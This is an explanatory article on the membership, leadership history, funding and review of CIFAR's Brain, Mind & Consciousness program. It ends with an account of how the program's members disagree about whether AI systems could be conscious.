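# The leadership and membership of CIFAR's Brain, Mind & Consciousness program

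## What is the program, and what do its titles mean?

CIFAR, formerly the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is a non-profit organization in Toronto, founded in 1982. It funds international networks of researchers, which it calls programs. Each program studies one broad question, draws its members from several disciplines and runs for a five-year term that CIFAR may renew. In March 2025, CIFAR's whole community consisted of 495 researchers at 206 institutions, according to *CIFAR renews programs in AI, child development and quantum materials* (Do, 2025).

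Brain, Mind & Consciousness is one of these programs. It started in 2014 and for some years was called the Azrieli Program in Brain, Mind & Consciousness. It studies the origins and mechanisms of consciousness, meaning subjective experience. A creature or system is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that creature or system. In July 2026, CIFAR's *Brain, Mind & Consciousness* listed three co-directors: Tim Bayne of Monash University, Liad Mudrik of Tel Aviv University and Anil Seth of the University of Sussex.

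CIFAR's researchers keep their university posts, carry on with their own research there and meet as a group a few times a year. Scholars at an institute for advanced study usually work in the institute's building instead. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED, 2017) called CIFAR's arrangement a "virtual" research model. ISED is the federal department that has helped to fund CIFAR since 1987, and it evaluates the organization from time to time.

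ISED (2022) found that CIFAR's funding mainly pays for bringing researchers together, while Canada's three federal granting councils largely pay for the research itself, including salaries and equipment. Of the 58 members at Canadian institutions who answered the department's survey question about this, 51 also had funding from those councils. The department put CIFAR's administrative costs at 11.8 percent of its spending between 2016 and 2021, excluding the national AI strategy that CIFAR also runs. Three comparable organizations, all with physical premises, each spent more than 20 percent on administration. The evaluators thought CIFAR's share was probably lower because it operates virtually, but they warned that the organizations' different structures make them hard to compare.

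Membership in the program is not employment by CIFAR. CIFAR may have contributed a lot or very little to a fellow's paper, and readers can't tell which from the fellow's title alone.

### The roles

CIFAR's *Fellows & Advisors* defines the titles used in all CIFAR programs. The table summarizes those definitions as of July 2026. The sum for Global Scholars comes from CIFAR's separate account of that scheme.

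| Title | Who holds it | Who issues the invitation | Money from CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-director | A fellow with a strong vision for the program and the ability to lead a group from several disciplines | CIFAR does not say | Presumably the same as for other fellows |
| Fellow | A researcher with an international reputation whose expertise suits the program's themes | The co-directors and advisors | Annual unrestricted research support |
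| Associate fellow | As for a fellow | The co-directors and advisors | CIFAR mentions none |
| Advisor | A senior scholar who guides CIFAR and the program as part of a committee | CIFAR does not say | CIFAR mentions none |
| Global Scholar | An early-career researcher who joins for two years | Nobody: candidates apply | CAD 100,000 over two years |

"Unrestricted" means that the researcher may spend the money on any research need, not just a single project. CIFAR defines fellows and associate fellows in almost the same words, and the only difference is that associate fellows do not receive this support. Several associate fellows in CIFAR's directory work at companies, including Google, which may be why they do not receive it, but CIFAR gives no such rule. Brain, Mind & Consciousness listed no associate fellows in July 2026.

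Invitations affect who shapes the program more than money does. Co-directors and advisors together decide whom to invite as fellows, and co-directors come from among the fellows, so the people in charge choose the pool from which their successors will come. This is an ordinary way to run a scholarly network, and probably a sensible one where members have to get along for years, but it means the composition of the advisory committee matters somewhat. Brain, Mind & Consciousness had four advisors, while CIFAR gives the norm as about six to eight per program.

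The program also departs from the usual pattern by having three directors. Programs have "a director or two co-directors", according to CIFAR's *Research Programs*. A program may also appoint an associate director, a post CIFAR describes as a leadership opportunity for emerging scholars, but Brain, Mind & Consciousness listed nobody under that title.

Some people have additional titles. One advisor is Advisory Committee Chair, one co-director is also a Tanenbaum Fellow, and one advisor is a Tanenbaum Advisor. The Tanenbaum titles look like named awards of the kind that universities attach to professorships, and CIFAR's definitions don't list different duties for their holders than for other fellows and advisors.

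### The Global Scholars scheme

CIFAR sets out the terms for Global Scholars much more explicitly than those for fellows, because people outside the program must be able to apply. According to its August 2026 overview, each scholar in the cohort serving from April 1, 2027 to March 31, 2029 receives CAD 100,000 in unrestricted support over the two years. The scholar's university administers the money, which the scholar may spend on research, students, conference travel or relief from teaching. CIFAR pays separately for travel to its meetings and asks universities not to deduct overheads.

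Scholars join a program as full members, or "equal participants" in CIFAR's words. They attend the same meetings as the fellows and advisors, present work in progress there and may apply for the same seed funds for joint projects. They also get a mentor from within the program and leadership training.

Candidates must have a doctorate or its equivalent and a full-time post at an institution of higher education or research. The post must involve leading independent research and supervising or teaching graduate students, so postdoctoral researchers are not eligible. Candidates for the 2027 cohort must have started their first such post between July 1, 2022 and December 31, 2026, though CIFAR generally extends this window by a year for each parental leave. Candidates can be of any nationality and live in any country, and they don't have to move.

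In return CIFAR expects scholars to:

- take part in their program's meetings, typically two a year, and in the annual meeting of all Global Scholars;
- join at least two online leadership workshops a year;
- submit a brief annual report;
- meet CIFAR's funders and other outside parties where appropriate;
- use the title and credit CIFAR in work that the program has supported.

After an eligibility check, a sub-committee of the program's own fellows and advisors judges the applications on research excellence, leadership potential and what the candidate would add to the existing membership. It may shortlist up to five candidates. A separate committee, which CIFAR describes as independent and which includes people from outside academic research, then interviews them. Each recruiting program takes at most three scholars. The program's members therefore control who reaches the final stage, but,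 unlike with fellows, others also have a say after that.

CIFAR says that an average of 6 percent of eligible applicants have succeeded each year since the scheme began in 2016. ISED's figures are consistent with this. It counted 1,554 applications and 72 scholars between 2016 and 2021, so just under 5 percent of all applications, eligible or not, succeeded.

Only some programs recruit in a given year. Five are recruiting in the 2026/27 round, including Brain, Mind & Consciousness, and applications closed on November 4, 2026. Six other programs took applications the year before, according to *The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) Global Scholars Program*, a University of Nigeria notice to its staff. This is why none of the fifteen scholars in the 2026–2028 cohort is in Brain, Mind & Consciousness. Their absence does not indicate a lack of suitable candidates or a loss of interest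 by CIFAR.

Global Scholars keep the title after their two-year terms end. All fourteen people whom CIFAR listed as the program's Global Scholars in July 2026 had finished their terms, the most recent of which ended in 2025. CIFAR calls cohorts up to and including 2025–2027 "CIFAR Azrieli Global Scholars" and the 2026 cohort "CIFAR Global Scholars", although in July 2026 its general directory still used the older title for at least two of the new scholars.

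### The renewal review

Fellows and advisors largely choose their own colleagues, but people from outside the program periodically judge the result. CIFAR reviews each program five years after it starts and again at the end of every later term. *CIFAR completes review of four research programs* (Farrow, 2020) describes the procedure that Brain, Mind & Consciousness went through in the autumn of 2019, at the end of its first term.

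The review process begins with a committee of four or five eminent researchers whose expertise bears on the program. They meet in person over two days, with a member of CIFAR's Research Council present as an observer, to assess what the program achieved in the past five years and what it proposes to do in the next five. They sit in on part of a program meeting and question the members, the advisors, and both the current and proposed leaders. The visit takes place before CIFAR has agreed to another term.

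The committee then writes a report around four criteria:

1. the significance and quality of the research;
2. the excellence and effectiveness of the leadership;
3. the excellence and appropriateness of the research team;
4. the potential impact, both scholarly and societal.

Half of the criteria on this list are about people, so a program with strong results could in principle do badly because the reviewers thought its leaders ineffective or its membership wrong for the plan. CIFAR does not say how the committee weighs the criteria, so it is hard to know how often that happens.

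The Research Council discusses the report and helps the president decide whether to recommend renewal or closure. The president takes the recommendation to the board of directors, which makes the decision. According to CIFAR's *Leadership*, the council consists of eminent scholars from a wide range of disciplines, while the directors come from Canadian business, research and the professions. Chonnettia Jones, who heads the organization Addgene, sat on both bodies in July 2026.

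The reviewers come from outside the program, which is the independence that matters most for judging whether its members have done good work. But CIFAR selects the reviewers, as ISED noted in 2017, and its president appoints and chairs the Research Council. It seems fairest to call the procedure an outside review that CIFAR commissions for its own use. Programs can fail the review, as one of the four in the 2019 round did.

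It is only partly clear whether the 2026 round followed the same steps as the 2020 round. In *CIFAR announces research program decisions for 2025-2026*, Do (2026) reported that independent expert panels and the Research Council made assessments, and then the board decided to renew Brain, Mind & Consciousness. This matches the order in 2020, but Do gave no panel size or criteria and did not mention a two-day visit or a program meeting. Do also did not list the president's recommendation as a separate step, though it may have been left out because the announcement was short.

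The emphasis may have shifted by then. A year earlier, in announcing that seven programs would come up for review in 2025–26, Do wrote that CIFAR's considerations "include" whether a program still needs CIFAR's support, has engaged enough with CIFAR's way of working, has a plan for impact that fits CIFAR's strategy, and complements the other programs. Leadership and team are not on this list. The seven reviews must be the ones that ended in March 2026 with six renewals and one closure, so these considerations very probably applied to Brain, Mind & Consciousness. They need not have replaced the four criteria of 2020, because the word "include" leaves room for others and it would be odd for a panel of scientists to stop asking who leads a program. The council and the board may well handle these questions about the portfolio while the panels still judge science and people, but CIFAR has not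 said so.

The program was founded in 2014 and renewed in 2020 and 2026, although CIFAR's web page for it lists both 2014 and 2026 under "Founded" and only 2020 under "Renewal Dates".

### What CIFAR leaves out

CIFAR does not appear to publish how much each fellow receives. Its definition of a fellow includes annual support but no amount, although CIFAR gives an exact figure for Global Scholars. It also does not say whether advisors get a fee, how long fellows' and co-directors' appointments last, or who makes the final choice of co-director. Its announcements of the 2020 and 2026 decisions do not name the outside reviewers.

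The closest available figure comes from ISED, a Canadian government department that broke down CIFAR's research spending by program. CIFAR spent about CAD 7.1 million on Brain, Mind & Consciousness between 2016 and 2021. Yearly spending rose from roughly CAD 680,000 in 2016 to a peak of CAD 1.9 million in 2019, then fell to about CAD 750,000 in 2021, when the reporting year covered only nine months. Dividing these totals by the number of fellows would not show how much support each fellow receives, because this spending also covers meetings and joint projects.

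## Who has led the program, and how has its membership changed?

Adrian Owen and Melvyn Goodale, neuroscientists at Western University in Ontario, proposed the program in 2013. Owen studies awareness in patients with brain injuries, and Goodale held a research chair in visual neuroscience. In April 2013, CIFAR had launched its first Global Call for Ideas, a competition for researchers anywhere in the world who wanted to start a new network.

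### The founding competition

An international panel picked seven finalists, according to Western News, the university's news service. CIFAR then helped the finalists work out their research questions and whom they would need on their teams, and they had until the end of February 2014 to submit full proposals. Four teams won, and one of the three losing teams also wanted to study the brain, using optical and computational tools to decipher its microcircuitry.

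Western News first reported 280 letters of interest, then gave the number as 260 when it reported the winners. Canada Excellence Research Chairs, the federal scheme that funded Owen's post, gives "more than 260", which is the safest figure to cite because it fits both. Roughly one entry in 65 or 70 succeeded.

Owen and Goodale proposed a network of neuroscientists, philosophers, ethicists and clinicians to find the biological basis of human consciousness that sets people apart from other species. This goal presupposes that human consciousness is special, and the program's aims had changed a good deal on this point by 2026.

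The four winners entered a start-up phase of six to 18 months, during which CIFAR was to choose each program's advisory committee, directors and members. CIFAR (2015) reported that Brain, Mind & Consciousness first met in March 2015, with Owen and Goodale as co-directors. CIFAR dates the program from 2014, when it was selected, but some accounts date it from 2015, when it began to meet.

### The first members

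The earliest substantial list of members is in *Brain, Mind and Consciousness*, an undated text from Brain Canada, a foundation that helped fund the program. *Brain, Mind and Consciousness* describes Anil Seth as a senior fellow and Goodale as co-director, so it must date from between 2016, when Seth joined, and early 2020, when Goodale stepped down.

Brain Canada counted 22 researchers at 18 institutions in nine countries, and named eleven of them:

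- Owen, Goodale, Tim Bayne and Lisa Saksida, all then at Western;
- Sheena Josselyn of the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, Laurel Trainor of McMaster University and Robert Zatorre of McGill University;
- Axel Cleeremans, Stanislas Dehaene, Marcello Massimini and Seth, all at European institutions.

Seven of the eleven worked in Canada, four of them at one university. Brain Canada may have picked out Canadian members because it funds Canadian research, so the other eleven could have been more international.

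Several of these early sources call members "senior fellows". CIFAR's current definitions of its titles don't include that rank, so senior fellows are probably best treated as fellows.

### Changes of director

Seth replaced Goodale as co-director in early 2020, and Owen stayed on. The University of Sussex, where Seth works, reported the news on January 20 in *Neuroscientist named co-director with leading consciousness research program* (Vowles, 2020). CIFAR announced it on March 26 in *Anil Seth named co-director of Azrieli program in Brain, Mind & Consciousness* (Rutka, 2020), the same day it announced the program's renewal.

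Sussex announced Seth's new post before CIFAR's board approved the program's renewal in February. The outside reviewers interview proposed leaders as well as current ones, so they had very likely met Seth as a proposed leader the previous autumn.

Goodale praised Seth for being as comfortable in philosophy as in cognitive and computational neuroscience. Seth hoped to work with other CIFAR programs and to give the program more influence outside universities.

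In 2024, CIFAR appointed two of the program's fellows, Bayne and Liad Mudrik, as co-directors. Bayne, who had moved from Western to Monash University in Australia, was the first co-director from a philosophy department. CIFAR doesn't seem to have announced the appointments separately. Khan (2024) reported them in *Shaping the Future*, a December review of the year's changes across all of CIFAR's programs. Khan called Bayne and Mudrik "the new Co-Directors of the program" and did not mention Seth or Owen. A reader could easily conclude that the program now had two directors, which may be why some accounts leave Seth out.

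The date Owen stepped down is harder to establish because CIFAR appears never to have announced it. In July 2026, CIFAR's *Brain, Mind & Consciousness* page listed Owen as a fellow, as does Western University's biography. But an old paragraph on the CIFAR page, about a long COVID study, calls Owen co-director, and the Royal Society's undated profile, *Professor Adrian Owen OBE FRS*, still describes Owen as directing the program.

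The Royal Society of Canada's profile *Prof. Adrian Owen* lists Owen as co-director. If the society wrote it when he was elected a member in 2022, he still held the post that year. He most likely left it in 2024, when Bayne and Mudrik took over, but the available sources show only that he had left by July 2026.

| Period | Co-directors |
|---|---|
| 2015 to early 2020 | Adrian Owen, Melvyn Goodale |
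| Early 2020 to about 2024 | Adrian Owen, Anil Seth |
| From about 2024 | Anil Seth, Tim Bayne, Liad Mudrik |

The program began with two directors from the same Canadian university and now has three on three continents, none of them in Canada.

### Who left and who changed roles

Of the eleven early members Brain Canada named, all but Josselyn, Saksida and Zatorre were still in the program in July 2026. Josselyn, who studies memory in mice, tested an idea that came from discussions at a program meeting. Research2Reality, a science outreach site, described Saksida as a fellow who studied how Alzheimer's disease alters brain circuits. Zatorre and Trainor gave a talk on music and the brain at a CIFAR event in 2016.

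At least two advisors have also left. David Menon of the University of Cambridge appears as an advisor in the paragraph on long COVID but not in the current list. Janet Werker, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, chaired the advisory committee at some point, according to an undated profile from the Centre for Brain Health.

CIFAR's general directory, *Fellows & Advisors*, does not list any of these five people either. This is weak evidence by itself that they left the program, since the directory also omits Eva Jablonka, whom the program's own page lists as a current advisor. CIFAR gives no date or reason for any of the five departures, and some of the five may have reached the end of their terms.

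Other members have stayed in new roles. Goodale was to remain as a fellow after 2020 but has since become chair of the advisory committee, probably as Werker's successor. Rafael Malach of the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel moved from fellow to advisor in 2024. Advisors help to decide whom to invite, so both still have a say in who joins. They are two of the four advisors who guide the program, and both helped to build it.

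Megan Peters is the only one of the program's 14 Global Scholars to become one of its fellows. Other programs have also promoted scholars. Khan reported that Louis-Patrick Haraoui, a scholar from 2021 to 2023, became a fellow of Humans & the Microbiome in 2024. None of the seven fellows who joined CIFAR that year went to Brain, Mind & Consciousness, which made all its changes from within.

The program's size has hardly changed. In July 2026 it had 19 co-directors, fellows and advisors at 16 institutions in nine countries, not counting former scholars. Brain Canada had earlier counted 22 researchers but did not say whether that included advisors or scholars, so the apparent small decline may not be real.

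### The Global Scholars

The table lists each scholar's institution as of July 2026, and some scholars have moved since they were appointed. Lucina Uddin, for example, was at the University of Miami when CIFAR (2018) announced that year's cohort.

| Cohort | Scholars in the program |
|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | Craig Chapman (University of Alberta) |
| 2017–2019 | Katherine McAuliffe (Boston College) |
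| 2018–2020 | Lucina Uddin (University of California, Los Angeles), Yaniv Ziv (Weizmann Institute of Science) |
| 2019–2021 | Megan Peters (University College London), Joshua Shepherd (Carleton University and University of Barcelona), Filip Van Opstal (University of Amsterdam) |
| 2021–2023 | Sahba Besharati (University of the Witwatersrand), Michael Cohen (Amherst College), Adeel Razi (Monash University) |
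| 2023–2025 | Catherine Duclos (Université de Montréal), Guillaume Dumas (Université de Montréal), Christopher Krupenye (Johns Hopkins University), Kanaka Rajan (Harvard University) |

The program took more scholars over time, up to four in 2023, one more than CIFAR's current limit for each program. It took none in 2020, 2022, 2024, 2025 or 2026.

The ten scholars named in 2024 all went to four other programs, Do (2024) reported in *Ten emerging research leaders named CIFAR Azrieli Global Scholars*. The twelve named in 2025 went to a different four, according to CIFAR. This suggests that programs take turns recruiting, as they did for the 2026 cohort. Ali Boyle, one of the 2024 scholars, joined a program called Future Flourishing, although Boyle's research on the minds of animals and AI systems would seem to suit Brain, Mind & Consciousness.

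The gap should end in April 2027, when the next cohort starts. Until then, the program's meetings will lack the group CIFAR created to bring in younger researchers.

### What the two renewals changed

In the program's first term, its members discussed the origins, development, uniqueness, mechanisms and neural bases of consciousness. Farrow wrote in 2020 that the program was at a "pivot point" and would move away from such broad exploration. It would keep its core questions about how the human brain produces consciousness and add the topics of education, aesthetics, art, and emerging technology and policy, particularly artificial intelligence and virtual reality.

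The aims that Do reported at the second renewal, in March 2026, look quite different. The program would study consciousness in humans, other animals and "synthetic biological systems", and had three goals:

- to identify the evolutionary functions of conscious experience;
- to develop clinical and computational markers for detecting it;
- to describe how much experience varies among people.

Do used the phrase "synthetic biological systems" without explaining it. The phrase would normally mean living tissue that scientists have engineered, which would exclude ordinary computers, although the program draws on artificial intelligence among other disciplines. Do also made no mention of education, art or virtual reality. The program may still work on them, but CIFAR no longer presents them as its direction.

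The larger change is in the program's central question. Owen and Goodale originally asked what sets humans apart, whereas in the 2026 aims humans are one case among several. CIFAR has not fully updated its program page, which still opens with the statement that the quality of human consciousness sets people apart from other species.

Neither renewal announcement lists fellows who joined or left. The program changed directors close to the first renewal and again about two years before the second. Bayne and Mudrik therefore probably helped shape the second set of aims, though CIFAR does not credit anyone in particular.

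Only two of the four programs that CIFAR chose in 2014 have survived both reviews.

| Proposal in 2014 | Later name | 2020 decision | 2026 decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, Mind & Consciousness | Unchanged, apart from the Azrieli name | Renewed | Renewed |
| Microbes & Humans | Humans & the Microbiome, then Healthy Microbiomes in a Changing World | Renewed | Renewed |
| Biology, Energy, Technology | Bio-inspired Solar Energy, then Accelerated Decarbonization | Renewed | To close by March 31, 2027 |
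| Molecular Building Blocks of Living Systems | Molecular Architecture of Life | Closed in 2020/21 | None |

CIFAR did not explain why it closed Molecular Architecture of Life. The program's small size alone is a poor explanation, because Brain, Mind & Consciousness was not much bigger. Molecular Architecture of Life had 18 fellows, advisors and scholars according to CIFAR's *Annual Report 2017-2018* (2020), compared with 68 in Quantum Materials.

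Do gave a partial reason for the 2026 closure, writing that CIFAR considers how well each program fits its interdisciplinary model. The two programs that survived combine natural science with the humanities or social sciences, while the other two stayed mostly within science and engineering. This would fit a preference for programs that combine distant disciplines, but four cases are too few to establish one, especially since CIFAR hasn't published the reviewers' reports.

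### Funders and the Azrieli name

When the program first met, its supporters were Brain Canada, the Henry White Kinnear Foundation, Richard M. Ivey and members of the Koerner and Lamarre families, according to CIFAR. Some members' titles include donors' names. In 2020, Goodale was an Ivey Fellow and Owen was a Koerner Fellow. The Tanenbaum titles that Mudrik and Malach hold are probably also named after a donor, since a notice by CIFAR (2015) listed the Lawrence and Judith Tanenbaum Family Foundation among its donors of at least $2 million.

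Brain Canada records a grant of $6,176,329 that started in 2014, half of it from Health Canada, the federal health department. Brain Canada lists CIFAR as the grant's partner, so the other half may well have been money that CIFAR raised. Adding the whole grant to CIFAR's other income for the program could therefore count some donations twice.

The program took the Azrieli name with a $10 million gift from Canada's Azrieli Foundation. CIFAR (2016) announced the gift on June 9, 2016, as the largest it had ever received from a philanthropic foundation. The foundation must have committed money earlier, because CIFAR's notice of July 2015 already listed it among donors of $10 million or more. The gift funded both the renamed Azrieli Program in Brain, Mind & Consciousness and the new CIFAR Azrieli Global Scholars scheme, but CIFAR did not publish how it divided the money between them.

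The program lost the name first. CIFAR still used it in March 2020, but Khan left it out in December 2024. By July 2026, the only partner listed on the program's page was an "Anonymous partner". The page does not list everyone who has funded the program's work. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Neuroscience of Consciousness Winter School in CIFAR's Brain Mind & Consciousness Program* describes a grant for its activities, chiefly a series of winter schools.

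The scholars scheme kept the Azrieli name for longer. The foundation was still supporting it when CIFAR named the 2025 cohort, but CIFAR dropped the name when it invited applications for the next cohort. The foundation is still connected to the scheme through the Azrieli Foundation Leadership Development Program, which now provides the scholars' leadership training.

CIFAR does not appear to have explained either change, and nothing on record points to a dispute. The Canadian Jewish News' *CIFAR gets record $10M from Azrieli for advanced research* reported in 2016 that both the program and the scheme would run for five years and then be reviewed. The simplest explanation is that the foundation's support for the program ended after a five-year term, while its support for the scholars was renewed and later narrowed to their training.

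## Who belongs to it now, and where do they disagree?

In July 2026, CIFAR listed three co-directors, twelve other fellows and four advisors. CIFAR gives their institutions and countries but not their fields, so the table adds each person's main area of work.

| Member | Role | Institution | Country | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tim Bayne | Co-director | Monash University | Australia | Philosophy of mind |
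| Liad Mudrik | Co-director | Tel Aviv University | Israel | Cognitive neuroscience |
| Anil Seth | Co-director | University of Sussex | United Kingdom | Cognitive and computational neuroscience |
| Axel Cleeremans | Fellow | Université Libre de Bruxelles | Belgium | Cognitive psychology |
| Steve Fleming | Fellow | University College London | United Kingdom | Cognitive neuroscience |
| Robert Kentridge | Fellow | Durham University | United Kingdom | Psychology of vision and attention |
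| Marcello Massimini | Fellow | University of Milan | Italy | Neurophysiology |
| Jason Mattingley | Fellow | University of Queensland | Australia | Cognitive neuroscience |
| Lucia Melloni | Fellow | Ruhr-Universität Bochum | Germany | Cognitive neuroscience |
| Adrian Owen | Fellow | Western University | Canada | Cognitive neuroscience |
| Aniruddh Patel | Fellow | Tufts University | United States | Psychology of music |
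| Megan Peters | Fellow | University College London | United Kingdom | Computational cognitive science |
| Catherine Tallon-Baudry | Fellow | École normale supérieure | France | Cognitive neuroscience |
| Laurel Trainor | Fellow | McMaster University | Canada | Psychology of hearing and music |
| Nicholas Turk-Browne | Fellow | Yale University | United States | Psychology of learning and memory |
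| Stanislas Dehaene | Advisor | INSERM-CEA Cognitive Neuroimaging Unit | France | Cognitive neuroscience |
| Melvyn Goodale | Advisory Committee Chair | Western University | Canada | Visual neuroscience |
| Eva Jablonka | Advisor | Tel Aviv University | Israel | Genetics and evolutionary theory |
| Rafael Malach | Advisor | Weizmann Institute of Science | Israel | Neurobiology |

CIFAR's page lists Mudrik as both a co-director and a fellow, and Peters as both a fellow and a former Global Scholar, so it is easy to count either person twice. Some of the page's text is also old, including the passage that still calls Owen co-director, and in July 2026 its newest news items were from June 2024. The list of names is a better guide to current roles than the paragraphs above it.

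### How many philosophers?

CIFAR describes the program as a meeting of neuroscientists, philosophers and psychologists. By main field, the 19 people are eleven neuroscientists, six psychologists or cognitive scientists, one philosopher, and Jablonka, who fits none of these groups well. The line between neuroscience and psychology is loose, and Mudrik, as Khan noted, belongs to a school of each. Someone else might classify several people differently, but 17 of the 19 would still be in neuroscience, psychology or cognitive science.

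Bayne is the only director or fellow based in a philosophy department. Mudrik has doctorates in both philosophy and cognitive neuroscience, according to CIFAR's *Liad Mudrik*. Two of the three co-directors have doctorates in philosophy, so the subject is much better represented in the leadership than in the membership.

Jablonka's department is History and Philosophy of Science, but CIFAR's *Eva Jablonka* calls her a theorist and geneticist. Her CV, *Prof. Eva Jablonka* (2025), lists degrees in biology, microbiology and genetics, earned before she joined Tel Aviv's institute for the history and philosophy of science in 1990. She brings more evolutionary theory than philosophy to the program. Joshua Shepherd, who has written on agency and moral status, would more clearly be a second philosopher, but Shepherd's term as a Global Scholar ended in 2021.

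The roster fits the 2026 aims unevenly. Do named four perspectives that the program combines: neuroscience, philosophy, artificial intelligence and developmental psychology. Developmental psychology has some coverage because Trainor and Turk-Browne both study infants. AI is represented mainly by Seth, who has a doctorate in computer science and AI and works in an informatics department but mostly studies brains. None of the 19 mainly builds AI systems.

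Animal minds are a similar case. Jablonka has written on how consciousness evolved, and two former scholars, Christopher Krupenye and Katherine McAuliffe, have studied animals' thinking and behavior. But CIFAR lists Kristin Andrews, a philosopher known for work on animal minds, as a fellow of a different program, Future Flourishing. Nobody on the list specializes in engineered living tissue, the most likely meaning of "synthetic biological systems". CIFAR also names law among the program's disciplines, but no member is a legal scholar. CIFAR approved the new aims only in March 2026, so the co-directors may not have recruited for them yet.

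### Seth's case against conscious AI

Seth's laboratory designs mathematical measures of the complexity of brain activity, which serve as markers of how conscious someone is. It also studies how the brain's predictions about the body contribute to the experience of being a self, according to CIFAR's *Anil K. Seth*.

Of the three co-directors, Seth has taken by far the most detailed public position on AI. He argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that AI is unlikely to become conscious if it keeps developing as it has, but that this becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like brains or living things.

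Seth begins by separating intelligence, or what a system can do, from consciousness, or having experiences. The two may still be connected in practice. Feeling regret, for example, plausibly requires the ability to compare what one did with what one might have done. But Seth thinks people confuse the two because they put humans at the center of things, think of humans as special, and project human qualities onto whatever seems humanlike. Language models are particularly likely to trigger these biases. Even saying that a model "hallucinates" implies that it has perceptual experiences, so Seth would prefer "confabulates", which means making things up without realizing it.

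Even if greater intelligence does not bring consciousness, engineers could try to build consciousness by copying the functions that scientific theories associate with it. This would work on a digital computer only if computational functionalism is true. Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on how a system is organized and what its parts do, whatever they are made of. Computational functionalism adds that the relevant organization is a computation, so running the right program would be enough for having a mind.

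Seth doubts this mainly because brains may do more than compute in the standard sense, which Alan Turing defined as applying a finite set of rules to symbols. Computers can only approximate some processes that involve continuous quantities or randomness. Only the order of the steps matters in a computation, while the exact timing may also matter in a brain. Electrical fields and freely diffusing chemicals might also play a part. Some biological functions, such as digestion and metabolism, need particular materials, so a simulation of digestion does not digest anything.

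From there Seth moves to biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. Life need not be carbon-based. The step to biological naturalism is the hardest to establish. Brains do things that a computer can only approximate, but consciousness may not depend on those things, or an approximation may be enough. Seth accepts that the argument gives reasons to doubt that machines could be conscious but does not prove it impossible.

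Seth has since taken the case to wider audiences. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (January 2026), he added that even AI that only seems conscious is a bad idea. In a conference talk that June, *The case against conscious AI* (2026), he rejected the idea that brains are computers made of meat.

### Objections from inside the program

Fleming disputes the sharp line that Seth and others draw between intelligence and consciousness. Fleming (2026) argues in *Unconscious by default?* that if "intelligence" covers every function a system performs, then anything cognitive scientists can measure in an AI counts as intelligence, however closely it resembles what accompanies consciousness in people. Studies have linked human consciousness to functions such as metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own mental states. Under such a broad definition, finding metacognition in a machine could never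 count as evidence that the machine is conscious.

In a commentary on Seth's paper, Fleming and the philosopher Nicholas Shea also argued that experiments must settle whether such functions need biological detail. Fleming finds it arbitrary to suppose that consciousness might depend on overlooked biology while planning and imagination do not. Even if some biological process is essential, engineers might one day reproduce it in silicon.

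Fleming calls both "of course AI is not conscious" and "your AI is probably already conscious" dubious, and agrees with Seth that fluent language misleads people. Fleming also suggests that moral status may depend on features of living things, such as frailty and the need to sustain themselves, rather than on consciousness. If so, an artificial system could have the functions people associate with consciousness without a claim to moral concern.

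The objection about definitions seems right, but it is weaker against Seth's longer paper, which allows that consciousness and some forms of intelligence may depend on each other. Seth could accept that metacognition is some evidence of consciousness in a machine but still consider it weak, because in humans it comes with a living body. The two would then disagree about how much weight to give such evidence.

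Dehaene, one of the program's four advisors, is further from Seth's position. In *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, a 2017 article in Science, Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider argued that consciousness arises from two kinds of computation, making information available throughout the system and monitoring the system's own processing. They thought that machines of the time mostly lacked these but could in principle have them. Seth, one of the program's co-directors, rejects this kind of view.

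Outside the program, many AI researchers expect machine consciousness. *AI and Consciousness*, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, cites a 2024 survey of 582 of them, in which 25 percent expected it within ten years and 70 percent by 2100. They are trained in building AI, so the survey is better evidence of what AI researchers believe than of who is right.

### Bayne and Mudrik

Bayne has written about whether consciousness comes in levels and about its unity, meaning the way that sights, sounds and thoughts seem to belong to a single experience. According to CIFAR's *Tim Bayne*, he is currently researching how scientists could validate new methods of detecting consciousness and whether a "consciousness metre" is possible.

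Bayne does not appear to have published a conclusion about AI consciousness comparable to Seth's, but this research bears directly on the question. Scientists have no established test of consciousness to check a new one against, so they need cases in which they already know the answer. The clearest are adults who can say what they experience. It is much less clear how far a test that works on those adults can be trusted for an infant, an octopus or a computer program. Language models are even harder to test because they have learned from human writing how people describe their experiences.

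Mudrik asks what conscious experience is for, how knowledge and expectations affect it, and which brain mechanisms produce it. Her laboratory mostly uses EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, along with measurements of what people perceive. It also uses virtual and augmented reality to make experiments more like ordinary life and registers its study plans before collecting data, according to Closer To Truth's *Liad Mudrik*.

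Mudrik and Bayne address AI directly in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), written with Patrick Butlin, Robert Long, Fleming, Peters and others. The paper proposes that researchers take scientific theories of consciousness, work out which features a system should have if a given theory is true, and look for those features in particular AI systems. The results should make them more or less confident that a system is conscious. Supporting this method doesn't commit Mudrik or Bayne to a view on whether AI will ever be conscious. But some of the theories it draws on assume that the right computation is enough for consciousness, which Seth doubts.

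Mudrik has also written a survey of consciousness science with two other members. In *Consciousness science*, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) write that rapid advances in AI make the need to understand consciousness more pressing. People can agree with this whether or not they think AI could be conscious, so it doesn't show that Mudrik shares Seth's biological view.

The program's three leaders have not stated a common position on AI. Its 2026 aims may be closer to Seth's view, since they mention synthetic biological systems and Seth considers lifelike systems better candidates for consciousness than ordinary computers.

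### The members' theories

These differences over AI stem from different theories of what consciousness is. Dehaene is a leading proponent of global workspace theory. It holds that the brain processes most information unconsciously in specialized areas, and that a piece of information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for memory, planning and speech all to use it. Broadcasting information in this way is a function that a machine could in principle perform.

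Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, identifies consciousness with the degree to which a system's parts affect one another as a single whole. Under the theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical structure and not the program it runs, so a conventional computer would have almost none however clever its software. Massimini has worked with Tononi on a practical measure that draws on the theory, though doctors can use it without accepting the theory. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and record the complexity of the response, which is high in people who are awake or dreaming and much lower in deep sleep or under many anesthetics.

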